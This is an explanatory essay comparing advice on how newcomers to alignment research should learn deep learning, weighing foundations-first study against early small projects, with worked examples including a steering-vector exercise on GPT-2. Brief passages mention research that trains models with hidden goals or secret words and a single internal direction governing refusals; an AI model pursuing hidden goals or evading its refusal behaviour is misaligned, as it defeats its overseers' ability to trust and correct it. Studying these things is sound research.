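# Learning deep learning first or starting alignment research early: how newcomers should prepare

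## The two kinds of advice and the knowledge they concern

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The field has no standard qualification, and many people who want to join it prepare by studying on their own, which the field calls upskilling. They receive two conflicting kinds of advice. Foundations first is the advice to study the relevant mathematics, programming and deep learning systematically before starting research. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on data, the method behind today's language models. Just-in-time learning is the advice to learn a minimum, start a project, and learn each further topic when the project requires it.

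Suppose a programmer has saved enough to stop working for six months. She uses Python every day, remembers some university mathematics and has never trained a neural network. At forty hours a week, she has a little over 1,000 hours. She could spend most of them on courses and run her first experiment of her own in the fifth month, or she could run a small and probably bad experiment in the third month and look up whatever she didn't understand. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety* (2025), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, would help with either plan because its 67 resources include both introductory courses and lists of starter projects. Her difficulty is deciding how to divide her time between courses and experiments.

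### Experiments and proofs

Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. For example, researchers have trained a language model to have a hidden goal so that they could test methods of detecting such goals against a known answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, is also empirical. It is an easy branch to learn alone because a beginner needs little computing power and can quickly find out whether their work is right.

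Theoretical alignment research proceeds by argument and proof. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, divides it into mathematical work, which ends in a theorem, a counterexample or a new framework, and conceptual work, which uses mathematics as one tool among others and relies more on judgement. He quotes Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a small theory organisation, who described most of his work as thinking up good properties for algorithms to have, checking whether algorithms have them, and looking for ones that do. Theorists rarely get empirical evidence that their work has gone wrong. Rogers-Smith thinks it is easy to get lost in such work, so he says theorists need strong research taste, meaning judgement, built by experience, about which questions and results are worth pursuing.

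The right preparation depends on the job as well as the method. Rogers-Smith separates research leads, who choose and run projects, from research contributors, who carry them out quickly. An empirical contributor needs strong programming skills and only moderate knowledge of alignment. An empirical lead can get by with moderate programming skills but needs strong research taste and a strong grasp of both alignment and machine learning. When he was writing, most leads had PhDs, though he could name ten people without one whose work he considered a lead's. He knew of only one organisation with contributor jobs in theory. A newcomer who does not ask which job an adviser has in mind can easily prepare for the wrong one.

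### What the foundations consist of

The foundations are the mathematics, programming, and deep learning theory and practice that newcomers learn from courses and textbooks before starting research. Empirical work on language models requires only a few of these topics, and one step of training a model uses nearly all of those few.

A language model takes some text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Almost all the code for this is in Python. The program turns the text into lists of numbers, or vectors, and multiplies them by large tables of numbers, or matrices; linear algebra is the subject that deals with both. The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At the end the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and probability theory supplies the usual measure of error, the loss:

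L = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If p was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which L changes as each weight changes. Training a network means making one small correction to every weight w, again and again:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The step size η is a small number that the researcher chooses. A common first exercise is to train a small network in this way to recognise handwritten digits.

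The transformer is the network design behind current language models. Its distinctive part, attention, lets the vector at each position in the text collect information from other positions. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give each of the others (only the earlier ones in models that generate text) and adds up information from them in those proportions. People who study transformers usually code a small one themselves. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a seven-level guide from 2022 for people who want to work as engineers on research teams, suggests checking the result by loading the published weights of a model such as GPT-2 into one's own code and comparing its outputs with the original's.

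Advisers mostly agree on this list but disagree about depth. *Levelling Up* describes much of the mathematics as optional for many kinds of engineering because standard software now computes gradients automatically. Rogers-Smith accepts that very basic linear algebra and calculus are enough to understand deep learning, but he expects thin foundations to cause problems sooner or later. He would have a student start deep learning after about a semester of mathematics and keep strengthening the mathematics alongside it. The forum post *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash and Thomas Larsen, 2022) recommends learning four subjects "very well" and leaving everything else until it comes up: linear algebra, the differentiation half of multivariable calculus, probability, and basic machine learning.

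Theorists need a different and much longer list of subjects. John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who want to do work like his, which he describes as fairly theoretical and drawing on models from many fields. It covers more than twenty subjects, including proofs, convex optimisation, information theory, game theory, economics, biology and statistical mechanics. In machine learning, he wants students to build as much as possible from scratch, and he considers a course that teaches people to call ready-made networks close to useless for theoretical work.

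### Preparation times and starting points

The shortest recommended preparation is in mechanistic interpretability. Since 2025, the advice there has been to spend at most one full working month, about 200 hours, coding a simple transformer and learning the main techniques. The next step is mini-projects, which are research exercises of one to five days, done for learning and usually dropped afterwards. The advice for empirical safety research more generally is similar, but with somewhat more preparation. Newcomers take one or two classes on the fundamentals and then do many manageable projects with good collaborators or a mentor.

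*Levelling Up* gives the most explicit estimate of hours, at least 100 to 200 for each of its seven levels. That comes to 700 to 1,400 hours in all, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. Its last two levels are reimplementation (coding a published method and comparing the result with the published one) and original experiments. *How to Be an AI Safety Research Engineer*, a guide for people changing careers, estimates about a year for upskilling and the job search together. John Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, first written in 2017 for a fellowship at OpenAI, sets no finishing date. He tells machine learning researchers to reserve regular time for study alongside their projects, since otherwise their knowledge is likely to plateau.

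| Advice | Year | How much preparation | Assumed at the start | For what work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time advice in mechanistic interpretability | 2025 | At most one working month (about 200 hours), then mini-projects | Basic Python, introductory machine learning | Independent empirical research |
| Just-in-time advice for empirical safety research | 2024 | One or two classes, then many small projects | Some coding, calculus and linear algebra | Empirical research |
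| Akash and Larsen | 2022 | Four subjects very well, the rest as needed; near the frontier in six to twelve months | Not stated | Alignment research in general |
| Rogers-Smith | 2022 | Python, about a semester of mathematics, a deep learning course, then a few reimplementations | No programming | Mainly empirical research and engineering |
| *Levelling Up* | 2022 | 700 to 1,400 hours, the last two levels being research practice | No programming | Research engineering |
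| *How to Be an AI Safety Research Engineer* | Undated | About a year, job search included | Varies with background | Engineering jobs |
| Wentworth | 2021 | Breadth over more than twenty subjects; no total given, but "multiple years" by Akash and Larsen's estimate | High-school level | Theoretical research |
| Schulman | 2020 | Continuing study beside research; early on, half textbooks and half papers | Research already under way | Machine learning research in general |

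These recommendations appear to range from a month to several years, but much of the gap comes from different starting points. The month in mechanistic interpretability begins after basic Python and introductory machine learning, and *Levelling Up* treats each of those as a separate level taking 100 to 200 hours. With those two levels added to the month, a complete beginner spends 400 to 600 hours before the first mini-project. On the seven-level plan, the same beginner spends 500 to 1,000 hours before starting to reimplement papers. The two ranges therefore overlap, and about half the time in each level goes to building and testing. These figures are not very reliable, because *Levelling Up* offers its hours as a very rough estimate from someone who was still hoping to become a research engineer and had not done everything on the list.

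More of the gap comes from what the preparation is for. Wentworth's years of study are for theorists, and he adds that nobody needs to cover every subject, because each one adds to the ideas a person can draw on and finishing the last has no special effect. The month of preparation is for independent research, and it is often enough for an academic laboratory. Most industry laboratories require considerably stronger engineering skills because their staff work in large codebases with hundreds of colleagues, and those skills take much longer to gain.

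Akash and Larsen use yet another measure. Their six to twelve months is the time it takes to get near "the frontier of alignment knowledge". This means understanding what the field has worked out so far, but not necessarily being able to run a sound experiment. They give no data for the figure, and one commenter on the post doubted the target itself, arguing that many researchers with important contributions hold PhDs and that it is hard to know how much keeping up with existing work is worth when nobody is close to solving alignment. Akash and Larsen concede that a newcomer can also make the opposite mistake and never learn the relevant mathematics.

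There is another reason to be cautious about every row of the table. Wentworth says that alignment researchers recommend wildly different ways into the field, and that they, himself included, tend to recommend the way they took. Such an adviser knows one path well but has not tried the others, and people for whom that path failed are seldom around to write guides.

Wentworth only partly advocates learning foundations first. He thinks skipping prerequisites is often a good idea, and he studied most of the subjects on his list because they bore on some problem that interested him. Alignment researchers call this backchaining: starting from a problem and working back to what one must learn to attack it. Just-in-time learners do the same, but Wentworth differs from them on how much to study. He tells students to study a lot because he traces his own main ideas to a great many places.

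For the programmer with six months of leave, the two schools disagree over at most about twelve weeks. She doesn't have time for theory on Wentworth's scale, and she doesn't need introductory Python. She does need introductory machine learning before she can start the one-month plan. That would take 100 to 200 hours and the plan another 200, so she would begin mini-projects between the eighth and tenth weeks. On the plan in *Levelling Up*, without its software level, she would begin reimplementing papers after 400 to 800 hours, between the tenth and twentieth weeks.

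## Studying the foundations first: the method and its reasons

Advisers who favour studying the foundations first recommend four stages: mathematics, a machine learning course or textbook, reimplementation of known models, and original work. This order makes sense if each stage makes the next one easier. The programmer with six months of leave would study for ten to twenty weeks before reimplementing a paper if she followed the longest plan open to her.

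The mathematics helps because it lets a student predict what correct code should do. Before training, a language model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V, so its loss starts near ln V. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a correct implementation should start near 10.8. A student whose program starts at 15 has a bug and can find it before training overnight. Without the probability theory, she would see the loss falling and assume the code was correct.

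According to *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, a short introductory text, most of deep learning is not difficult to understand, but it combines linear algebra, calculus, probability, optimisation, signal processing and more. If the difficulty comes mainly from the number of parts, it helps to learn them one at a time, in the order a course or textbook gives them.

Schulman advises people starting a research career to spend a lot of time reimplementing published methods. They understand a method much better after coding it than after reading about it. They also find out quickly whether their work is right, because they already know what score a correct version reaches. Original experiments have no known score to compare against. As Schulman points out, a good idea can seem not to work at all because one detail is wrong, while other ideas fail whatever one does. A beginner whose first original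 experiment fails can't tell which has happened. If she has already reproduced several published methods with the same code, a bug is at least a less likely explanation. Schulman thinks people are ready for original work once they can easily reproduce the best published results.

### Hilton's curriculum

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, published a syllabus for the third stage in 2022. His deep learning curriculum consists of papers and exercises, chosen to his own taste, on topics that matter for aligning language models. He wrote it for newcomers who already know the basics of deep learning. He warned that most of them would find it pretty challenging, especially without a mentor, so he added advice on prerequisites and easier alternatives. Less than two years after publication, 965 GitHub users had starred it, according to the code catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

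Several learners have posted their solutions. One, who had some deep learning experience from work and online competitions, also logged their hours.

| Topic | What it involves | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Coding a transformer and training it on Shakespeare | 20 |
| Scaling laws | Measuring how performance changes with model size and data | 15 |
| Training at scale | Splitting one training run across several processors | 15, unfinished |
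| Optimisation | Methods of adjusting the weights | Skipped |
| Modelling objectives | What a model learns to predict | Skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | Training a program by rewarding its successes | 36 |
| Alignment | Tuning a language model towards outputs that people prefer | 30 |
| Interpretability | Working out what a trained network computes | 8 |
| Adversarial training | Training on inputs chosen to make the model fail | 10 |

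The exercises are small versions of real research. For the first topic, the GitHub user hollymandel built a transformer and tested it on reversing a sequence before training it on Shakespeare (*deep learning curriculum solutions*). Reversal is a sensible first test because the right answer is obvious. Each output also depends on a distant position, so the model can't get it right unless attention works.

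The second topic concerns the finding that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. If N is the number of weights, the relation is roughly

L ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the researcher estimates from experiments. With b = 0.1, a model ten times as large has about 79 per cent of the loss. On logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, and the student has to produce that line by training many networks. hollymandel did so with networks that recognise handwritten digits. The learner with the log took about 15 hours over a similar experiment and describes it in *DLC T2 Scaling Laws*. Part of the work was finding a suitable step size for each size of network. With one step size for all of them, the larger networks might do badly only because the step didn't suit them, and the line would bend for the wrong reason. A student can read about scaling laws for a week without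 meeting this problem.

To learn reinforcement learning, hollymandel first trained a program to balance a pole using the simplest form of policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that came before high scores. Next, hollymandel coded PPO, a refinement that limits how far one update can change the program's behaviour, and used it to land a simulated spacecraft. Schulman developed PPO, and AI companies later used it to tune language models with human feedback.

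The learner with the log thought the curriculum well worth doing but often found it hard to know whether an answer was correct, because Hilton supplied no standard solutions. In the alignment topic, the tuned language model never did better than the untuned one. The learner suspected that the model and the data were too small but couldn't confirm this. These difficulties weaken Schulman's argument about feedback, because published scores are usually for models that a student can't afford to train, and a smaller version may have no known score for comparison.

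The other obstacle was hardware. The learner never finished the topic on training at scale because it was hard to use several GPUs at once in a rented online notebook. Another student, working alone through a newer university course on building language models, completed most of the assignment tasks but skipped a few parts because of too little GPU memory. Industry labs train on many GPUs, so someone studying at home is likely to miss some of the experience those employers value.

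The curriculum takes fewer hours than Hilton's warning might suggest. Seven topics, one of them unfinished, took about 134 hours, and all nine would take about 170 at that rate. The programmer would first need 100 to 200 hours of introductory machine learning, so at forty hours a week she would finish between the seventh and tenth weeks. She would start mini-projects at about the same time on the one-month plan in mechanistic interpretability. She has never trained a network and would probably be slower, but even if the nine topics took her twice as long, she would finish by the fourteenth week. These estimates rely on one person's log, so they can't support much more than a rough comparison.

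### Textbooks against papers

Schulman thinks most machine learning students are wrong to stop reading textbooks after their courses. A conference paper typically has one main new idea and a background section too brief to learn from. Readers usually spend longer on its notation and terminology than on the idea, and they must start again with the next paper. A good textbook presents decades of ideas in a sensible order and in one notation. He also recommends PhD theses, especially their opening and closing chapters, where an expert gives a unified view of a field's past and future.

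This argument works best for settled knowledge. In one university's deep learning course, the lectures on optimisation, regularisation (ways to stop a network from merely memorising its data) and image networks come with textbook chapters, while the lecture on large language models comes with a research paper and an online course. Hilton also built his curriculum around papers. Schulman acknowledges that researchers need to read many papers to reach the frontier, and he recommends that beginners divide their reading about evenly between textbooks and papers. The programmer could sensibly use a book for linear algebra and probability, which change little, but she may not find a good one for language model methods published last year.

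His other argument, that knowledge plateaus without regular study, concerns people who are already doing research. He accepts that a project teaches the background it requires, but daily work uses a limited set of methods, and a researcher can become comfortable with those and stop learning new ones. Someone who learns just in time could accept all of this, because Schulman recommends studying alongside research from the beginning and gives no reason to postpone a first project.

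Schulman's own PhD shows how study and projects can support each other. He spent the first half trying to make a robot tie knots in rope. The project unexpectedly required trajectory optimisation, the calculation of good paths of movement, and his work on that became the project's most influential result. In the second half he wanted a simulated humanoid to learn to run. Many other researchers were then improving Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible action, because DeepMind had just used it successfully on Atari games. Schulman had already decided that it was a poor approach to running. He stayed with policy gradients, partly because they suited his deep knowledge of optimisation, and that work eventually led to PPO. He probably learned optimisation partly from the knot project and partly from books, as one of his two favourite textbooks is on numerical optimisation,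 but he doesn't say how much he learned from each.

### Tools from other fields

John Wentworth, whose *Study Guide* is for theorists, gives a different reason for studying widely. He says the first one or two encounters with a subject bring most of the benefit, because the student learns what questions it answers and what tools it has. She can look up details she forgets, but only if she knows there is something to look up. He also argues that a problem nobody yet understands requires tools from outside its own field, including some with no obvious connection to it, because people would already understand the problem if the field's own tools were sufficient.

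The first part is a real difficulty for just-in-time learning, in experiments as well as theory. Suppose the programmer tests two models on the same 50 questions and they score 60 and 70 per cent. If she has never heard of a standard error, she will probably conclude that the second model is better. But if the scores are treated as two independent samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. Nothing in the project would have prompted her to look this up, because the code ran and produced two scores. The second part is less certain, since a problem may also stay unsolved because few people have worked on it or because the necessary data do not exist yet.

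Even if Wentworth is right about both, his argument favours a shallow first pass over many subjects rather than working through every exercise in one textbook before opening another. One commenter on the guide thought he went too far towards breadth and advised studying one or two small topics in extreme depth, because people who only ever study the basics learn to overlook details. Wentworth himself needed many passes to learn linear algebra well, through three textbooks, two courses, and then two more courses on linear systems. He warns that the subject will probably seem very abstract the first time, with few good examples of its use.

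Wentworth's remedy is to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. He also suggests studying any field that has good tools for modelling a system you would not know how to model. He distrusts subjects that are supposed to be very general but seldom help in practice, and he includes a lot of high-level mathematics among them. When a commenter argued that real analysis, abstract algebra and topology were important foundations, Wentworth replied that those were the prerequisites he would skip. He had learned the relevant parts of measure theory, the rigorous basis of probability, through mathematical finance.

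The method still takes a long time. Wentworth told a reader that most of the material had taken him five to six years, starting in high school, and that saving more than a year or two would require better study materials. He found it plausible that some people, though not most, could go twice as fast outside college. Another reader, who had studied much of the list, returned after four years and wrote that it had been fun and useful for modelling the world, but that it was still unclear whether it would help to improve the world.

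### Concepts met inside a project

Another argument for studying the foundations first is that someone who learns a concept during a project may not think of it in other settings. CharlesRW, a user who admits to a heavy bias towards study, makes this argument in *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, a question thread on the forum LessWrong. CharlesRW says that starting from a problem gives the learner research experience, saves time and puts each new idea to immediate use. But CharlesRW calls the immediate use a mixed blessing, because the learner may build her understanding of a concept on an untypical case.

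Suppose the programmer's first project is to switch off part of a small language model and measure how much its predictions change. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same tokens, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

In her project this number grows as the predictions move, so she may remember it as a distance, even though the order of P and Q matters. If P gives two tokens 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then D(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and D(Q‖P) is about 0.37. She may also miss that the average loss in ordinary training equals the divergence from the true probabilities of the next token to the model's predictions, plus a constant that training can't change. A student who had learned the general idea first would be more likely to recognise it in both places.

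CharlesRW makes three smaller claims for studying from the bottom up. He says learners feel less pressure to finish a topic and move on, and see how a field has developed when they take its ideas in order. He also says they gain connected knowledge that helps them see when to use each tool, whereas spaced repetition (reviewing facts at growing intervals) only preserves isolated facts. These are his personal judgements, and he calls one of them a bet. Experiments on worked examples test a related claim, that beginners learn more from studying solved problems than from attempting unsolved ones.

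Studying in order has a similar fault, since, as CharlesRW concedes, students may learn only the central examples. Exercises on small models can also mislead. *Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus* reports that moving layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, made no difference to performance. That may well hold for a small model. In deep transformers the position matters, and engineers usually normalise before each component because this makes training more stable. A student could carry the wrong lesson to a large model from this exercise as easily as from a project.

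CharlesRW ends by recommending that newcomers study linear algebra, probability and similar basics for their own sake, but says that for most other theories they need only know roughly what each is about and can return to it when they need it for a problem.

### Contact with the problem

Thomas Kwa, who answered the same question after about a year of upskilling, thinks that following Wentworth's guide means learning too much background before working on the problem. In *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, he bases this on what conceptual research involves. Suppose a theorist wants an AI system to have some desirable property, such as conservatism. She has to decide which properties she wants before she can formalise any, then decide how to formalise conservatism or whether to drop it. Kwa considers these questions philosophy, and knowledge of economics or dynamical systems doesn't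 settle them. Textbooks may give her ideas but not research experience, and he expects her theorems would probably be useless.

Kwa also draws a different conclusion from Wentworth's point about unknown tools. Students in a mature field learn the mathematics that has already proved useful, while those in a young field might need any branch of it. Kwa finds it "a bit perverse" to respond by learning every branch first. He thinks it would be better to make some progress on subproblems that other people have isolated, and so narrow down which branches are needed.

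Much of this applies only to theory. Empirical researchers need a short list of subjects, and hardly anyone disputes what is on it, so they are unlikely to spend years on the wrong mathematics. Kwa himself saw interpretability as quickly becoming a field with agreed methods. His point about experience does apply to empirical work. No textbook teaches a student to notice that an experiment answers the wrong question. Reimplementing a paper teaches this only in part, because the student doesn't choose the question, so a student who finishes all of Hilton's exercises still has more of this skill to learn.

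Kwa and CharlesRW differ less than their starting points suggest. Kwa tells newcomers to learn the obvious mathematical prerequisites, learn the rest as it comes up, and work up to posing and solving small problems. For him the prerequisites were linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms, most of which he already knew. CharlesRW would also have people study linear algebra and basic probability in their own right. Kwa's advice is therefore easiest for people with a background like his. Others would need to learn the prerequisites before moving on to small problems.

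In a third answer, Roman Leventov thinks the question has no general solution because the right mixture depends on the goal. A candidate for a job at a large laboratory should find out which subjects the hiring manager values and study those. Someone founding a company around a specific alignment idea needs more depth at the start than someone who hasn't chosen one. He would mostly backchain for work on AI governance.

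### How much study comes first in current teaching

Long preliminaries can also discourage learners. Some deep learning courses open with the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives, and theorems about approximating the loss, before students have seen any working code. Critics compare this with school mathematics, where teachers promise that years of drill will pay off and most pupils leave before it does. Building everything from scratch can wear people down too. *Deep learning pedagogy is hard*, written by a learner, criticizes courses for rebuilding neural networks from the ground up and then applying very specific techniques to toy problems. The same person had done basically the same thing in exercises for another course a year earlier, which suggests that teachers find the pattern hard to avoid.

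University teachers can keep the preliminary stage short if their students arrive prepared. Hewitt begins *COMS 6975*, a PhD seminar at Columbia University on interpreting and aligning language models, with a three-week intensive review of the mathematics, the architecture and the training methods. Students then present and criticise research papers. Hewitt puts foundations before research, but three weeks is only enough to review the material for students who have already learned most of it.

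The *Alignment 201 curriculum* (2022), a reading course meant to bring people to the frontier of research discussion, lists courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning among its prerequisites. It also advises most people who intend to work on alignment to get significantly more machine learning experience before reading the whole curriculum, because their own engineering or research projects should generally come first.

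The machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman combines books and projects in *dlr*, a list of exercises for people new to deep learning. Each exercise should take one to five days. The student consults textbooks when a task requires it, and after each step she sends her code to a mentor to check. A mentor's check would have settled the doubt about the failed alignment exercise in Hilton's curriculum. The programmer studying alone has no mentor, so she needs exercises whose results she can check herself, such as the GPT-2 comparison in *Levelling Up*.

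## Learning through small projects: the method and its reasons

The one-month plan in mechanistic interpretability has three stages: a month of basics, a few weeks of mini-projects, and then sprints of one to two weeks each. The programmer starts research with large gaps in her knowledge and fills most of them when an experiment requires it. She can stop for half a day to study some background.

### Basics, mini-projects and sprints

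The month of basics favours breadth over depth. After coding a small transformer, the programmer learns four techniques well enough to use each on a small model, with the documentation open, and to explain it to a friend. In activation patching, she copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which ones cause a behaviour. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from those values. A sparse autoencoder splits the internal values into many components, of which only a few are active at once. For the fourth technique, she collects the texts that most strongly activate one part of the model and looks for what they have in common. She probably won't feel ready after a month, but she moves on anyway, because newcomers with an academic background tend to read papers for months before they write any code.

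She then spends two to four weeks on mini-projects. A typical one reproduces the main result of a paper and extends it a little. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal space largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Repeating the experiment on another model is easy because she can reuse the original data. Looking for a direction for some other concept is harder because she has to build the data herself. Other mini-projects start without a hypothesis. For instance, she can take a model that researchers have trained to keep a word secret and try every method she knows to find the word. Working out what is happening may take more than half of such a project, so she sets herself limits. If she learns nothing in two hours, she changes her approach, and after two or three dead ends she can pick another problem.

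The newcomer ends each mini-project with a post-mortem of at least an hour, writing down what she tried, what worked, what went wrong and what she would do differently. If she finds that she spent half of a three-day project on a bug that a test on two prompts would have exposed in five minutes, she can start the next project with that test. She loses little by abandoning a mini-project, because nobody else needs the result.

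In the sprints she begins to choose her own questions and write up her results. After each sprint she holds another post-mortem and drops the project unless it is going very well. If she starts mini-projects between weeks 8 and 10 of her leave, she reaches the sprints between weeks 10 and 14. That leaves 12 to 16 weeks, enough for at least six sprints.

The same method can fit into a weekend. The *mechanistic interpretability quickstart guide*, written for a hackathon run by Apart Research, has participants start on a problem and turn to the learning material whenever they get stuck. Its stated aim is only that they might do something useful.

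### Why skills with quick feedback come first

A feedback loop is the time between doing something and finding out whether it was right. It varies greatly between skills, so a learner with 16 weeks for research gets far more practice at some than at others. The last column of the table assumes that the learner works forty hours a week and makes one attempt after another, with typical loops of an hour, two days, two weeks and two months.

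| Time to feedback | Skills | Attempts in 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; reading a single result | About 640 |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up | About 40 |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea | About 8 |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | About 2 |

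The programmer practises debugging first because she can become competent at it in a month, whereas two attempts will hardly teach her to find good ideas. Being able to debug also makes the slow feedback on her ideas more reliable. If broken code keeps making good ideas look bad, after a year she may have learned the wrong lessons about which ideas work.

The table oversimplifies in one respect, because a quick skill can have slow parts. A newcomer can learn to run an experiment in an afternoon, but she may take days to notice a small mistake in how she split the text into tokens, and learning to see that a result doesn't support her claim usually takes much longer.

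Research taste depends mostly on skills in the last two rows, so the plan leaves it for later. Schulman considers the ability to choose the right problems even more important than technical skill, but he also sees no shame in working on other people's ideas, and he tells newcomers to ask experienced researchers for them. A beginner can get a question from a mentor or extend a published paper, but she can't as easily rely on others to notice that her code is wrong.

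A newcomer can get feedback on her research taste a little faster. Before meeting a mentor, she can write down what she expects the mentor to say about each of her ideas, then ask about every large difference. Without a mentor, she can read a paper's introduction, predict its methods and results, and read on to check. This gives her an answer within the hour, although published papers are a biased sample of ideas.

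### Testing ideas early

Alignment researcher Lawrence Chan argued for running experiments early in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, published about a month after the release of ChatGPT. He had met many newcomers who had read a few machine learning papers and a larger number of forum posts, and were trying to combine several recent ideas into one ambitious project. Such a person may spend months on a detailed plan and then discover that the components don't work as expected.

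He uses "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on whether a belief is right. Writing code doesn't count until the experiment has run. A theorist can do it too, but only with a formalism detailed enough to prove new and non-trivial theorems about the idea. He gives four reasons for doing it early. A newcomer's own ideas are probably bad, because much knowledge in machine learning is unwritten. Published claims may be misleading or hold only in the original setting. Methods that work can fail when someone else tries them, because the paper left out an assumption or a code detail. Finally, a concrete example reveals misunderstandings when the newcomer asks someone for advice.

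His evidence comes from his own failed projects. Around the end of 2016 he spent a month on language models with a tree-shaped structure, because sentences seemed to have one. Most of the month went on software problems. He now thinks he would have learned much sooner that the idea was wrong if he had used small models and an artificial task designed to favour trees. In another project he relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, because well-known professors had published impressive results with them. Several months of work produced nothing. A few months later an engineer at the same research centre found that many of these methods, including the one he had used, often failed to approximate simple distributions in four dimensions.

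These are stories told in hindsight, and Chan picked cases in which a quick test would have saved time. He doesn't count the good ideas that a quick test would have led people to abandon, though Schulman's point about one wrong detail suggests there are some. Still, the Bayesian example is persuasive, because the engineer's test took little effort and had a known answer. The test also resembles the reimplementation recommended by those who favor learning foundations first. Chan also advises reproducing each unfamiliar algorithm separately before combining them.

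Chan advises listing the ways a project could fail and testing the most threatening one first. If a difficult component isn't the main uncertainty, the researcher can use a substitute for now. For example, a researcher who wants to study debates between language models can begin with human debaters. A commenter added that researchers must eventually get results on more than toy examples, and Chan agreed.

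In December 2024 he reviewed the post. He thought its main idea had held up and wished he had added that small concrete results keep people motivated. But he would no longer actively recommend the post, because alignment research had become much more empirical and other people had since published the same advice. He had also warned in the original of the opposite mistake, where researchers trust only results, refuse to ask why anything happens, and end up searching almost blindly for small improvements. That mistake probably deserves more attention now than it did in 2022, because more newcomers begin with experiments. Studying the underlying theory is one remedy.

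### Few classes and many manageable projects

The 2024 advice for empirical safety research reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of experiments. It suggests about twelve hours for a first pass over the technical basics: five on an intuition for machine learning, three on backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) and four on transformers. It recommends one or two classes. Further classes are easy to take but teach fewer practical skills than projects. When reproducing a paper, it is enough to reproduce the main results.

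Most new ideas in deep learning fail, so researchers who can test ideas quickly have a better chance of finding one that works. Suppose one idea in ten works and a researcher has four weeks. If each test takes two days, she can try ten ideas, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If each takes two weeks, she can try two, and the chance falls to 19 per cent. These figures are right only if her tests give the right answer, which a beginner's tests often don't.

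Small projects still have some prerequisites. According to *AGI safety career advice*, a 2023 post, people can start deep learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics and pick up the rest as they go, but coding skill matters much more at the start. The programmer already has that skill, but someone without it would spend her first mini-projects learning Python.

### A happiness vector, step by step

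One exercise from the month of basics shows how much knowledge even a small project requires. The learner tries to make a small model such as GPT-2 write more cheerful text by changing its internal values, without retraining it. As text passes through a language model, each layer adds to a vector for each token. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If happy and sad texts produce systematically different vectors, subtracting the sad vectors from the happy ones gives a steering vector, and adding it to the residual stream should make the model's writing happier.

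The programmer first asks a larger language model for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. At this step she needs to know that the difference between the two groups will include everything that separates them, not only mood. If the happy prompts are mostly about holidays and the sad ones about hospitals, her vector will partly encode holidays. She can reduce the problem by asking for pairs matched by subject and then reading all 64 prompts.

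Next she runs GPT-2 on the prompts and records the residual stream at a middle layer. She has to know that the data has one dimension for the prompts, one for the positions in the text, and one for the 768 numbers that the smallest version of GPT-2 keeps at each position. Because prompts differ in length, the software adds padding tokens to the short ones, and she has to leave these tokens out of any average.

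She then calculates the vector. If h is the residual stream at the chosen layer,

v = (mean of h over the happy prompts) − (mean of h over the sad prompts)

Here she meets one of the exercise's two known traps, which is that the first token of each prompt doesn't behave like the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. This vector is typically close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds such spikes at the first position in nearly every model tested, whatever the token means. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same fixed way in every prompt and pushes it towards a direction that later processing amplifies.

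Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the first token's activation has length 3,000 while the other nine have length 300 each. The first token adds 300 to the mean, and the other nine together add at most 270. If the happy and sad prompts have equal numbers of tokens, the first token's contribution largely cancels when she subtracts. But if the happy prompts have ten tokens and the sad prompts have twelve, the first token adds 300 to the happy mean and 250 to the sad one, so the vector keeps a component of length 50 that comes from prompt length rather than mood.

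She can avoid this by leaving the first token out of both means. She can also check for it, because the very large values in GPT-2 sit in three coordinates, 138, 378 and 447, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). If those three dominate her vector, she has probably included the first token. Full stops and line breaks can produce similar spikes in some models, so a set of happy prompts that all end in exclamation marks could still distort the vector.

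Now she generates text while adding the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

h′ = h + c × v

She can also go wrong with the coefficient c. If c is too small, she sees no change, and if it is too large, the model repeats words or writes nonsense. The useful range depends on the model, the layer and the length of v, so she has to try many values. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Negative values are a useful check because subtracting a real happiness vector should make the text sadder.

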